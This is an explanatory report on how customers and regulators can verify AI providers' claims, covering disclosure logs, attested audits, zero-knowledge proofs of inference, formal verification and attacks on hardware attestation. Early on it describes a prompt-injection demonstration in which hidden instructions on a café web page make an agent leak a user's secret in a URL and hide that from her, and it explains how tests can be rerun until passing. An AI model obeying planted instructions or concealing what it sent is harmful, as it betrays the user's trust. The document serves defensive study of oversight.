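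### A log of what leaves the TEE

A TEE keeps the operator from reading a prompt in memory, but an agent inside it may still send parts of the prompt to a search engine or another company's service. The provider may also need some information to investigate misuse. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) presents CORDE, a system that follows the rule "confine or declare": data derived from a user's prompt stays inside the TEE unless the software first records its exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read.

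The AI service and the log run in separate TEEs. The service can send data out only after the log confirms storing the record, and an automated check of the program's code looks for ways around this restriction. The log numbers each user's records and signs the latest number, so a user who receives 40 records and a signed total of 41 knows that one is missing. The service also attests to the key of the log it writes to, to stop a provider from showing users a second, cleaner log.

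Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with an invented secret. A user gave the secret to an agent, told it not to share it, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden malicious instructions to put the secret into a web address, open that address and not mention it. The agent did so and replied with only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the user could find the full address, including the secret, in the log.

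Such a log could also have exposed MiniMax's link-opening security software, because a system like CORDE would have required the software to record each link before opening it.

The recorded contents and recipient are integrity-bound evidence, because the software sends exactly what it recorded. The recorded reason for sending the data is still a compliance claim. For the stolen secret, the logged reason was "execute the model-selected external tool", which was accurate but would not have alerted anyone. The system also relies on the provider not doing anything that leaves visible traces, such as sending data in a code that only it can read. If a provider realised that some users never look at their logs, those users would have little protection.

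Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks that involved frequent calls to outside services. The average task took 154.3 seconds with the log and 153.7 without it, an increase of 0.44%. They also compared the log with 13,402 requests that the outside services received, and every request had a matching record. The percentage increase was small partly because the model was slow. The records took about 0.8 seconds per task, which would be a larger share if the model finished in 15 seconds.

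### Who chooses the test

All these systems can make it hard to lie about the result of a computation, but they differ in who chooses which computation to run.

| System | What a valid record proves | To whom | Who chooses the test or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | This guardrail program handled this answer, and this prompt if the hash includes it | The agent's user | The developer, though users can refuse a guardrail they don't trust |
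| Attestable Audits | The model that gave this answer got this score on this test | Users and regulators | The auditor, in agreement with a regulator |
| Laminator | This measurer got this figure from this model and data | Customers, auditors or regulators | The developer, with outside certifiers vouching for the data and the measurer |
| PAL\*M | This operation turned these inputs into these outputs on protected hardware | Anyone who later receives the record | Whoever requests the operation |
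| Grant evaluation | The approved model and rules produced these scores from this text | An auditor or appeal board | The funding agency |
| CORDE | The log contains every disclosure of this user's data, with its contents and recipient | The user | The system's designers set the rule, and the provider decides what to disclose |

A developer that chooses its own test can pick an easy one, or repeat a hard one until the model passes. Suppose a model's answers vary from run to run, so that it has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The developer can then publish only the attestation from a passing run, and every hash and signature in it will be valid.

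Results from Schnabl and colleagues suggest that chance can decide whether a model passes a test. Their compressed model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in the three setups without a GPU, and they attribute the differences mainly to randomness in how the model chooses words. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed twice and failed once. On ToxicChat, a rate of 2.4% is 12 responses out of 500, so one or two unlucky responses could decide a close result.

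Their protocol makes secret retries difficult because each run uses a new key and the auditor must send the test again, so the auditor knows how many times the developer has tried. With Laminator, the developer can hold the test data and repeat the measurement alone. A transparency log would expose these repeated attempts only if the developer had to record each one before learning the score.

When the test is kept secret, users can see that a model scored well on a test with a particular hash, but not whether the questions were hard or relevant to them, so they have to trust the auditor and regulator who agreed on it. An audit also applies to only one version of the model, so any change to the weights requires a new test. A guardrail proof doesn't require this, since the developer can replace the agent every day without changing the wrapper. If a service changes often, its provider could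 have each major version of the model audited and supply a guardrail proof with each answer.

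## Can mathematical proof replace trust in hardware or operators?

A user who relies on an attested guardrail or test score also relies on the company that made the chip. Two kinds of mathematical proof could reduce this need for trust. A cryptographic proof shows that one computation was correct, and the user can check the proof on an ordinary computer without trusting the machine that did the work. Formal verification shows that a program has some property, such as never writing to a file, on every run covered by a mathematical model of the machine.

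A cryptographic proof could show a customer that Claude produced the answer on her screen. Formal verification could show that the program serving Claude never saves a prompt, but she would still need evidence that the provider's server runs that program.

### Checking a result without repeating the work

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a customer asks a server to multiply A by B, and the server returns C:

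```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

To get the top left number in C, the server combined the first row of A with the first column of B: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The customer could repeat all four of these calculations, but Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a method that is much cheaper for large matrices, called Freivalds' algorithm. One version works like this:

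1. The customer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3.
2. She multiplies B by them, which gives 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38.
3. She multiplies A by those results, which gives 1 × 28 + 2 × 38 = 104 and 3 × 28 + 4 × 38 = 236.
4. She multiplies C by her random numbers, which gives 19 × 2 + 22 × 3 = 104 and 43 × 2 + 50 × 3 = 236.

The two pairs match, so she accepts C. If the server had returned 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 239, and she would have rejected it.

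The server has to commit to C before it learns the random numbers. If it knew they were 2 and 3, it could change the top row from 19 and 22 to 22 and 20, because 22 × 2 + 20 × 3 is also 104. With 1 and 5, the true row gives 129 and the false one 122. If the customer picks each number at random from a range of 2 billion, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 billion chance of passing.

For 2×2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications, while recomputing the product takes 8, so the check saves nothing. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion to recompute the product.

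### From secret weights to a short proof

The customer in this example can see both matrices, but companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret. They could instead use a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The process has four main steps:

1. **Commitment.** The provider encodes the weights so that changing even one of them changes much of the encoded version. It then hashes the encoded version and publishes the result as a fingerprint of the model.
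2. **Constraints.** The provider runs the model on the prompt, records the intermediate values, and writes each step as an equation that these values must satisfy, such as 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.
3. **Random checks.** The provider combines the equations using random numbers, so that one false equation would almost certainly spoil the total. It then reduces the claim about this long sum to claims about a few values.
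4. **Opening.** The provider reveals a few randomly chosen pieces of the encoded data, with hashes that show they belong to what it committed to. Random masking numbers stop these pieces from revealing the weights.

The provider computes the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so the customer doesn't need to send them. If the provider changed a value to suit the random numbers, the random numbers would change too.

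Matrix multiplication is easy to express as equations because it consists only of multiplication and addition. Models also have non-linear steps, which Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify in *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* as the reason these proofs take so much computation. Suppose a model has to divide 100 by 16 and round down to 6. The provider can write this as 100 = 16 × 6 + 4. But 100 = 16 × 5 + 20 is also true, so the proof must also show that the remainder is less than 16. For more complicated functions, the provider can show that the input and output appear together in a table of correct pairs. A long prompt can require millions of these extra checks.

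Proofs take more computation for larger models because each token passes through billions of weights, and the provider has to record and encode the intermediate values as well as calculate them.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source system that proves which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists collaborators from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters.

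Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Citing the technical report, 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that many of its layers contain 128 "experts", and that the model selects one of these for each token, plus another that it always uses. About 17 billion parameters are therefore active for each token. FlashProve does the heavy computation only for the active experts, but it also proves that the model selected the right ones. It keeps the weights in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU in segments, so a single H100 GPU is enough.

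The provider needs about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving one request of 1,024 tokens takes about 58 seconds, but the provider can prove 24 together in 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds each. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that each proof is 18.78 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

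Earlier systems either handled much smaller models or took far longer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) reported the first efficient proofs of complete answers from a language model, using GPT-2 and Gemma 3. VerInf, another open-source system, had already produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick, but the proof took up 93.6 GB. In August the start-up Attestable published fast results for Google's Gemma 4 31B, with prompts of up to 16,000 tokens. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test.

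| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 17.7 hours |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | Under 0.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 17 seconds |

FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf on the same model, but some of that gain comes from hardware. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much less powerful than an H100.

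The figure of 110 tokens per second counts the tokens in the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed only the first token of the answer. When the team checked every answer token instead, proving did not take measurably longer, and the system processed about 39 answer tokens per second.

### What the proofs cost a provider

Proving 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software took to process the same tokens. The ratio rose to about 94 when that software ran at its highest tested load. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, proving one request costs less than a cent. A hospital could easily afford that for an important answer, but a company that wanted to prove every answer would need dozens of GPUs generating proofs for each GPU running the model.

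Customers can reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. FlashProve allows this because the provider answers first and produces the proof later, on separate hardware. Suppose a reseller secretly uses a cheap model for 5% of 10,000 answers, and the customer checks 100 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one answer from the cheap model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. Proving 1% of answers would add about 70% to the provider's GPU time. However, a single malicious answer would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, and even if the customer checked it, she might already have acted on it.

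Merbaum and colleagues avoid most of the computing overhead for models with public weights. In their system, the server does the matrix multiplications and sends the results to the customer's computer, which checks them with a refined version of Freivalds' algorithm and does the non-linear steps itself. The server does almost no extra work. Over a fast network, a laptop that couldn't run a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model alone received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second. This seems much more practical than FlashProve for open models, but a company with secret weights can't use it, because the customer's checks depend on data computed from the weights.

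### What FlashProve leaves open

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic described the FlashProve release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which is shorter than many documents people give to chatbots. The proof also describes a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers normally use floating-point numbers, which round differently. If the two versions rank different tokens as the best next one, an answer from an honest provider could fail the check. A provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, but would then have to make sure that the conversion hadn't made the answers worse.

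A proof also identifies the weights only by their fingerprint, so a reseller could publish a cheap model's fingerprint under an expensive model's name and still produce valid proofs. Customers therefore need to get the fingerprint from the developer or from an evaluator who has tested the model. An evaluator could ask for proofs during the test, and customers could later check that the answers they receive came from weights with the same fingerprint.

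To check a proof, the customer also needs the exact input. The seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt would have had to disclose them or risk failing the check.

Claude did much of the work on FlashProve, including the code, and its choices can be hard for people to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs, to prove three properties of the protocol:

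- **Completeness:** an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes.
- **Soundness:** a provider has only a negligible chance of passing with a false claim.
- **Zero knowledge:** the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the claim itself.

杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports that Lean proofs make up 95% of the published files, or nearly 400 MB. Lean checks each step, so nobody has to read all of that, but people do have to read the theorems and decide whether they state the right properties.

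The team wrote one verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so customers would normally use another one, written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the C++ version could still have a bug that the tests missed. Pogorelec adds that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code.

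The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there shouldn't let a false claim through, since a sound verifier would reject it. But a bug could leak information about the weights, for example if the program reused its masking numbers. The customer is therefore better protected than the company that owns the model.

### Proving what a program can never do

The theorem about FlashProve's Lean verifier is an example of formal verification. A formal proof covers every possible input, whereas even a million tests could miss a mistake.

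One common method is to find an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the program. For a program that mustn't save prompts, the condition might be "no file is open for writing". The proof shows that the condition is true when the program starts and that no instruction can make it false, so it holds however long the program runs.

In December 2026 Kang presented Confine, a project that applies formal verification to zero data retention. It consists of two systems, Bastion and Verity.

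Bastion presents a proof about llama2.c, a small existing program that runs Llama 2 models. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. It covers any weights in the Llama-2-7B format, so no backdoor in the weights could make the program write prompts to disk.

Kang's team didn't have to modify llama2.c, and the proof covers the compiled program instead of the source code. That matters because a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce errors. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have worked on the same problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers everything a small Linux program does, down to its instructions for ordinary PC processors.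 With such a proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the compiler.

Bastion doesn't show that the answers are correct. The program at the other end of the pipe could also save whatever it receives, so a provider would have to verify that program too.

Verity covers more of the service, but its team designed the service for verification and proved its properties for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Verity proves that the service performs the model's calculations correctly, that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the answer goes back through the requesting customer's encrypted channel. Other proofs cover how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory.

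Suppose Alice sends a service her medical record and Bob then asks it a question. Models keep intermediate results in a temporary store called a key-value cache, and if the service reuses that memory without clearing it properly, some of Alice's data could affect Bob's answer. An ordinary memory-safety check might miss this because the program is allowed to read that memory. Verity's proof rules it out by showing that each answer depends only on the current request, so Bob's answer must be the same whatever Alice sent.

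That property alone doesn't ensure deletion, because a program could store Alice's record for ten years without letting it affect anyone's answer. To support a retention promise, a proof also has to cover every way the record could leave the program or stay in memory, which is why the proofs about output and memory reuse matter.

Both systems differ greatly from the software that runs the largest models. Qwen3-0.6B is more than 600 times smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, and large services rely on GPU code that programmers have heavily tuned for speed. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) describes an attempt to verify such code. TensorLean's developers proved 83 of 149 GPU routines correct and found 38 bugs. This is encouraging because the method works on real GPU code, but proving a multiplication routine correct does not establish what the rest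 of the service does with a prompt.

### The hardware that formal verification still needs

Confine relies on a TEE's attestation to show that the provider is running the verified program. The TEE also has to keep the operator out of the program's memory. If someone found a way to read that memory, the prompt would leak even though the proof that the program never writes files would still be correct. The processor has to carry out instructions as the mathematical model assumes. If the proof covers only one program, the operating system around it needs separate checks, because it might copy memory to disk on its own when memory runs short.

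Formal verification therefore replaces trust in the programmers and their reviewers, but not trust in the chip. In the earlier example, unreliable software lowered the customer's confidence from 0.998 to 0.90. A proof that covered the whole control could recover most of that loss.

### Which controls a proof can cover

FlashProve needs no trusted hardware because the customer checks the mathematics herself. But it proves only that certain weights turn a certain input into a certain output.

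| Claim | Cryptographic proof of inference | Formally verified program in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| This model gave this answer | Yes | Yes, if the proof covers the model's calculations and the hardware works |
| A guardrail model approved this answer | Yes, if the provider also commits to the guardrail and proves its verdict | Yes, if the proof covers the guardrail and the hardware works |
| The provider didn't keep the prompt | No | Only for copies that the verified program handles |
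| Nobody stole the weights | No | Only for thefts through the verified program |

MiniMax could have proved that its model wrote every answer while its security software kept saving links from the prompts. Proofs of inference can even conflict with deletion, because the provider needs the prompt again to generate the proof. It would have to keep the prompt until then or ask the customer to resend it.

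A proof reveals nothing about the weights to the customer, but it doesn't protect the servers where the provider stores them. A thief who copied the weights and the files behind the commitment could produce valid proofs, and the owner's proofs would also remain valid.

Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help regulators check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. For example, a company might have to show that it used its chips to answer customers instead of training a stronger model. But as 孙 points out, the proofs show only that the company did the declared work, and it could still be training another model at the same time. To rule that out, a regulator would need reliable information about how many chips the company has and what each can do.

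Cryptography can also protect prompts by never revealing them to the server. Suppose the server holds matrix A from the earlier example, and the customer wants to multiply it by the private numbers 5 and 7. She adds secret random numbers, say 40 and 60, and sends 45 and 67. The server returns 179 and 403. She subtracts 160 and 360, the result of multiplying A by 40 and 60, and gets the correct answer, 19 and 43. Even if the server stored everything it received, its operator could not recover her numbers from it.

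Merbaum and colleagues offer this as a privacy mode, with a shortcut that lets the subtraction run with little computation. The mode requires public weights. It also requires a round trip between customer and server for each multiplication, so it is practical only over very fast connections. They suggest using it inside a data centre, where a GPU in a TEE could offload most of its work to unprotected GPUs without exposing the prompt to them. The customer would still have to trust hardware, but only the GPU in the TEE.

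## How can hardware attestation be forged or misdirected?

Apart from proofs like FlashProve's, nearly every method so far relies on a chip to sign only true reports. Chipmakers designed these chips to stop particular attackers. Intel's goal for TDX, according to *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), is to protect sensitive workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". Typically, a customer such as a bank rents a cloud server and worries about hackers and curious technicians. The cloud company also wants the protection to work, because it sells that protection to customers.

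When an AI company attests its own controls, the party with a reason to cheat may also own the server, so it can open the case, change the parts and take as long as it likes. Chutes, which hosts AI models, writes that "asking users to take our word for it" would defeat the purpose of using a trusted execution environment (TEE). Users can avoid relying on Chutes's word only if the hardware can withstand tampering by Chutes itself.

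### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and one of its memory modules. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) encrypt their memory, so someone who monitors this connection should learn nothing useful.

Early TEEs on PCs protected a small amount of memory and encrypted the same data differently each time they wrote it. Servers need to protect far more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that Intel raised the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte by switching to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Suppose a program writes either "approve" or "reject" at one address. An observer who knows what it wrote on Monday and sees the same encrypted value on Tuesday knows Tuesday's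 decision too. Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, used this kind of repetition to recover secret keys.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Under $1,000 | Stole an attestation key |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Got around the protection of encrypted memory, with full read and write access on SGX |
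| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5, the current type | Under $1,000 | Stole an Intel attestation key, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

All three attacks require physical access to the server. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, suggests that maintenance staff or a government could get this access, and says the attack leaves no trace. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15. A news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says TEE.fail takes three minutes.

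The difference between Intel and AMD in the last row affects whether an attacker can forge attestations. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them. On AMD's chips, Chuang and colleagues took keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. This is serious for that program's users, but it doesn't let the attacker sign false attestations.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

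A stolen attestation key lets its holder deceive every customer who relies on that key, so it can harm more people than a leaked prompt, which harms the person who wrote it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that an attacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without protection.

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example had used a server with Intel TDX, and the vendor had stolen that server's key. The clinic sends a new nonce. The vendor writes a report containing the nonce, the measurement of the approved software and its own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the measurement matches the reference value, so the clinic encrypts the patient's notes to the vendor's public key. The vendor decrypts them on a server without a TEE.

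Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest trust level. They used it to sign a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and the report still passed Intel's signature checks at that level. A customer who compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected this report, but the researchers could have written in the right measurements just as easily.

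The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's check without stealing a key from NVIDIA. A forged CPU report removes any assurance that approved software has checked the GPU and connected only to it. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran a chat service with no TEE protection using dstack, software from the inference provider Phala.

Forgery requires a deliberate decision, so attestation still catches honest mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 200 vendors without the control in the earlier example wrongly believe they have it. They have no reason to forge a report, so their attestations would fail. If 20 of the other 100 bought an interposer and forged a report, a valid attestation would still raise the customer's estimate to 800/820, or 0.98. If all 100 did, the estimate would be 800/900, or 0.89, the same as for a written promise under a law that deterred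 every deliberate lie.

### The chipmakers' position

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but they say such physical attacks fall outside what their products promise to stop. Intel (2025) said it had described this limit in a 2021 paper, and declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept to that position a month later in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. The article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks.

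The exclusion partly reflects what the companies can fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't change the memory encryption in existing processors with a software update. Server TEEs would need new hardware for encryption that resists these attacks, and the researchers think making that encryption work for large memories will take further research.

Schneier, a security writer, objects to chipmakers excluding physical attacks, since physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He is right when the AI company owns the servers, because the chipmakers have then excluded the most likely attacker. A customer who reads only that Intel (2026) offers "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" wouldn't know about this exclusion. But the objection is too broad to cover servers rented from an unrelated cloud company. The AI company's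 staff can't walk in and attach an interposer there, and attestation still limits what they can do remotely.

Some research systems have the same gap. PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues that attests to how a developer trained or tested a model, excludes memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs from its threat model. A developer that ran PAL\*M on its own servers could use either.

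### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer for DDR5 servers, built from $159 worth of parts, that makes the memory ignore chosen writes. Server TEEs don't check that the data they read is the latest version, so the processor accepts the old data. For example, if a protected program changed a retention setting in memory from 30 to 0 and the interposer blocked the write, the program would later read 30 with no sign of a problem.

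Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the interposer, and can do everything else remotely. A server's owner already has the necessary software control and physical access.

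De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine on TDX with software of their choice and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed the false measurement with its real key. The attack did not require stealing the key, so even perfect key storage would not have prevented it.

Intel had recommended an optional, stronger mode of TDX as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode stopped DDRop from reading another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine. A company that wants to misrepresent its own software needs only to forge that measurement. The researchers also interfered with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but they report forged attestations only on Intel TDX.

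Other attacks on AMD's chips don't require physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor, that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The chip stores this secret in permanent fuses, so a firmware update can't replace it. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack, in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Guarding the building doesn't prevent either attack if the company that controls the hypervisor is the one cheating.

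### A genuine report from the wrong machine

An attacker who can't forge an attestation report may be able to use a genuine one from another machine. In this relay attack, the attacker's machine presents the genuine machine's report as its own, and the client sends its data to the attacker.

In the clinic example, including the server's public key in the signed report prevents this. Most internet services use TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, and the two sides agree on a new key for each connection. A service that uses "attested TLS" has to tie its report to that key agreement.

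In a toy version of the key exchange, all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The server picks the secret number 3 and sends 5³, which leaves 10. The client picks 4 and sends 5⁴, which leaves 4. The server then computes 4³ and the client computes 10⁴, and both get 18, which they use as the key. An attacker who intercepts their messages can pick 7 and send the client 5⁷, which leaves 17, in place of the server's 10. The client then shares a key with the attacker. If the attestation covers only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward a fresh, genuine report from the server, and the client can't tell from it that the 17 came from someone else.

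SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven existing ways of tying an attestation report to a connection, and that none prevented relay attacks. The flaw, listed as CVE-2026-33697 with a high severity rating, affects products including Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp data, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The developers of Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, also described their design's limits in *TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina) after Sardar and two colleagues reported problems in January.

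Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues, in response to some headlines suggesting that the flaw might have no fix, that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in confidential computing, but the distinction is sound because software developers can replace a protocol but not the memory encryption in a processor.

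*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes putting a hash of the server's own number into the signed evidence. In the toy example, the genuine report would contain a hash of 10, which wouldn't match the 17 the client received. The attacker could send 10 instead, but couldn't work out the key without the secret 3. (With real numbers, finding the secret by trial and error would take too long.) The genuine machine must also refuse to attest to the attacker's 17, so it attests only to numbers from its own active connections. The design should undergo the same formal analysis that exposed flaws in the earlier ones.

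The IETF has set up a working group called SEAT to standardise attested TLS. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter, so it must examine its designs mathematically as well as through discussion.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) thinks the danger is narrower than the seven failures suggest. If a report covers the server's TLS certificate, an attacker needs either the matching private key or the chip's attestation key. Sakurai assumes that these keys leak only through physical attacks, which seems optimistic because software bugs have also exposed many private keys.

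A diversion attack is possible even when every key is safe. Two machines can run identical approved software, one in a guarded data centre and the other in an attacker's garage with an interposer attached. Their measurements are the same, so a client redirected to the garage machine sees nothing wrong. To detect the attack, the client needs evidence of where the machine is or who controls it.

### Revoking keys

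A chipmaker can revoke a stolen key by adding it to a list of keys that verifiers should reject. This works only after someone discovers the theft, and a company that steals the key from its own server won't report it. Even after researchers disclosed SGX flaws in 2022, vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months, according to a timeline from the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

Revocation also relies on the machine being able to get a new key and carry on safely. After TEE.fail, a replacement key would pass through the same memory with the same encryption. With DDRop there is no stolen key to revoke, so the verifier would have to find out that someone had tampered with the machine and then reject the machine itself.

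### Showing who controls the machine

Most responses to these attacks add a second signature, from an organisation that vouches for the machine's physical security. In Sakurai's system, the organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The client verifies the attestation as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the certificate.

This helps even against a forged report. The chipmaker's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor, so an attacker who extracts the key from a server outside the organisation can sign only as that server, which isn't on the organisation's list. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate itself when it sells the machine, without waiting for the chipmaker.

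Sakurai compares this system, TEE Anchor, with several others, including Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes DCEA, which links the TEE to a TPM on the same server.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Works only with AMD's chips, and mainly for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only with Intel's chips |
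| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | The customer must trust that organisation's physical security |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and 300 to 550 milliseconds for its signature |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, which keep a joint register | Someone has to verify each machine, which is slow and expensive |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Amazon and Microsoft sign statements that a protected machine is in their cloud, but that Google had no such signature for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. The author could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked as if it came from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix. Intel's endorsement tools weren't available when that post appeared, but Sakurai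 had reported by September 2026 that Intel was shipping them.

According to the same post, every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had controls on who could run a machine or added them. None said that a valid attestation alone would be enough to join.

These schemes are a real improvement when an AI company rents its servers. The cloud company vouches for the building, the chipmaker vouches for the processor, and the AI company can't forge either signature remotely. But when an AI company owns its data centre, or a cloud company sells its own AI service, the customer is trying to check the same organisation that vouches for the machine. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The certificate would then prove only that the company owns the machine, and its promise not to tamper would again be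 a self-attestation.

### Sealed hardware

A tamper-evident enclosure would help guard against tampering by the owner. An outside inspector could install the server in a sealed case and return to check the seals, or sensors could erase the machine's keys when someone opened it. Banks already store cryptographic keys in small sealed devices like this. AI servers are harder to protect this way because they are large, run hot and need regular repairs. Each repair would require a new inspection, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say their interposer takes only minutes to install. The inspector would also have to seal the server before the owner first had unsupervised access to it.

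A machine's behaviour alone may not reveal an interposer. The TEE.fail equipment slowed the memory, which an inspector might notice remotely, but DDRop runs at full speed. This problem would be especially serious for states that verify each other's computing, since each would suspect the other of tampering.

A longer-term research programme, a four-year effort within the Trustless TEE Initiative, aims to build a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing tends to destroy those variations, so the key would be harder to steal. The design wouldn't by itself stop an attack like DDRop, which changes what the chip signs without taking the key.

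### Several independent chips or operators

A customer could require signatures from chips made by different companies, but the server's owner has physical access to all of them. If an attacker had a 10% chance of defeating each of two chips, the chance of defeating both would be 1% only if the chances were independent, and shared physical access means they aren't. TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD chips, and a forged Intel report was enough to make a genuine NVIDIA report misleading.

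Separate operators are more independent. Suppose three unrelated companies run the same safety test on the same model, and each has a 5% chance of being dishonest. All three would be dishonest in only one of 8,000 cases, and a single honest company would expose a false score. This only works if the test gives repeatable results, and the model's owner has to pay for three runs and trust three sets of machines with the weights.

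Sending a patient's notes to all three companies would instead increase the risk of a leak, because any one of them could leak the notes. The chance of at least one dishonest recipient would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single company.

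## What can a genuine attestation leave unproved?

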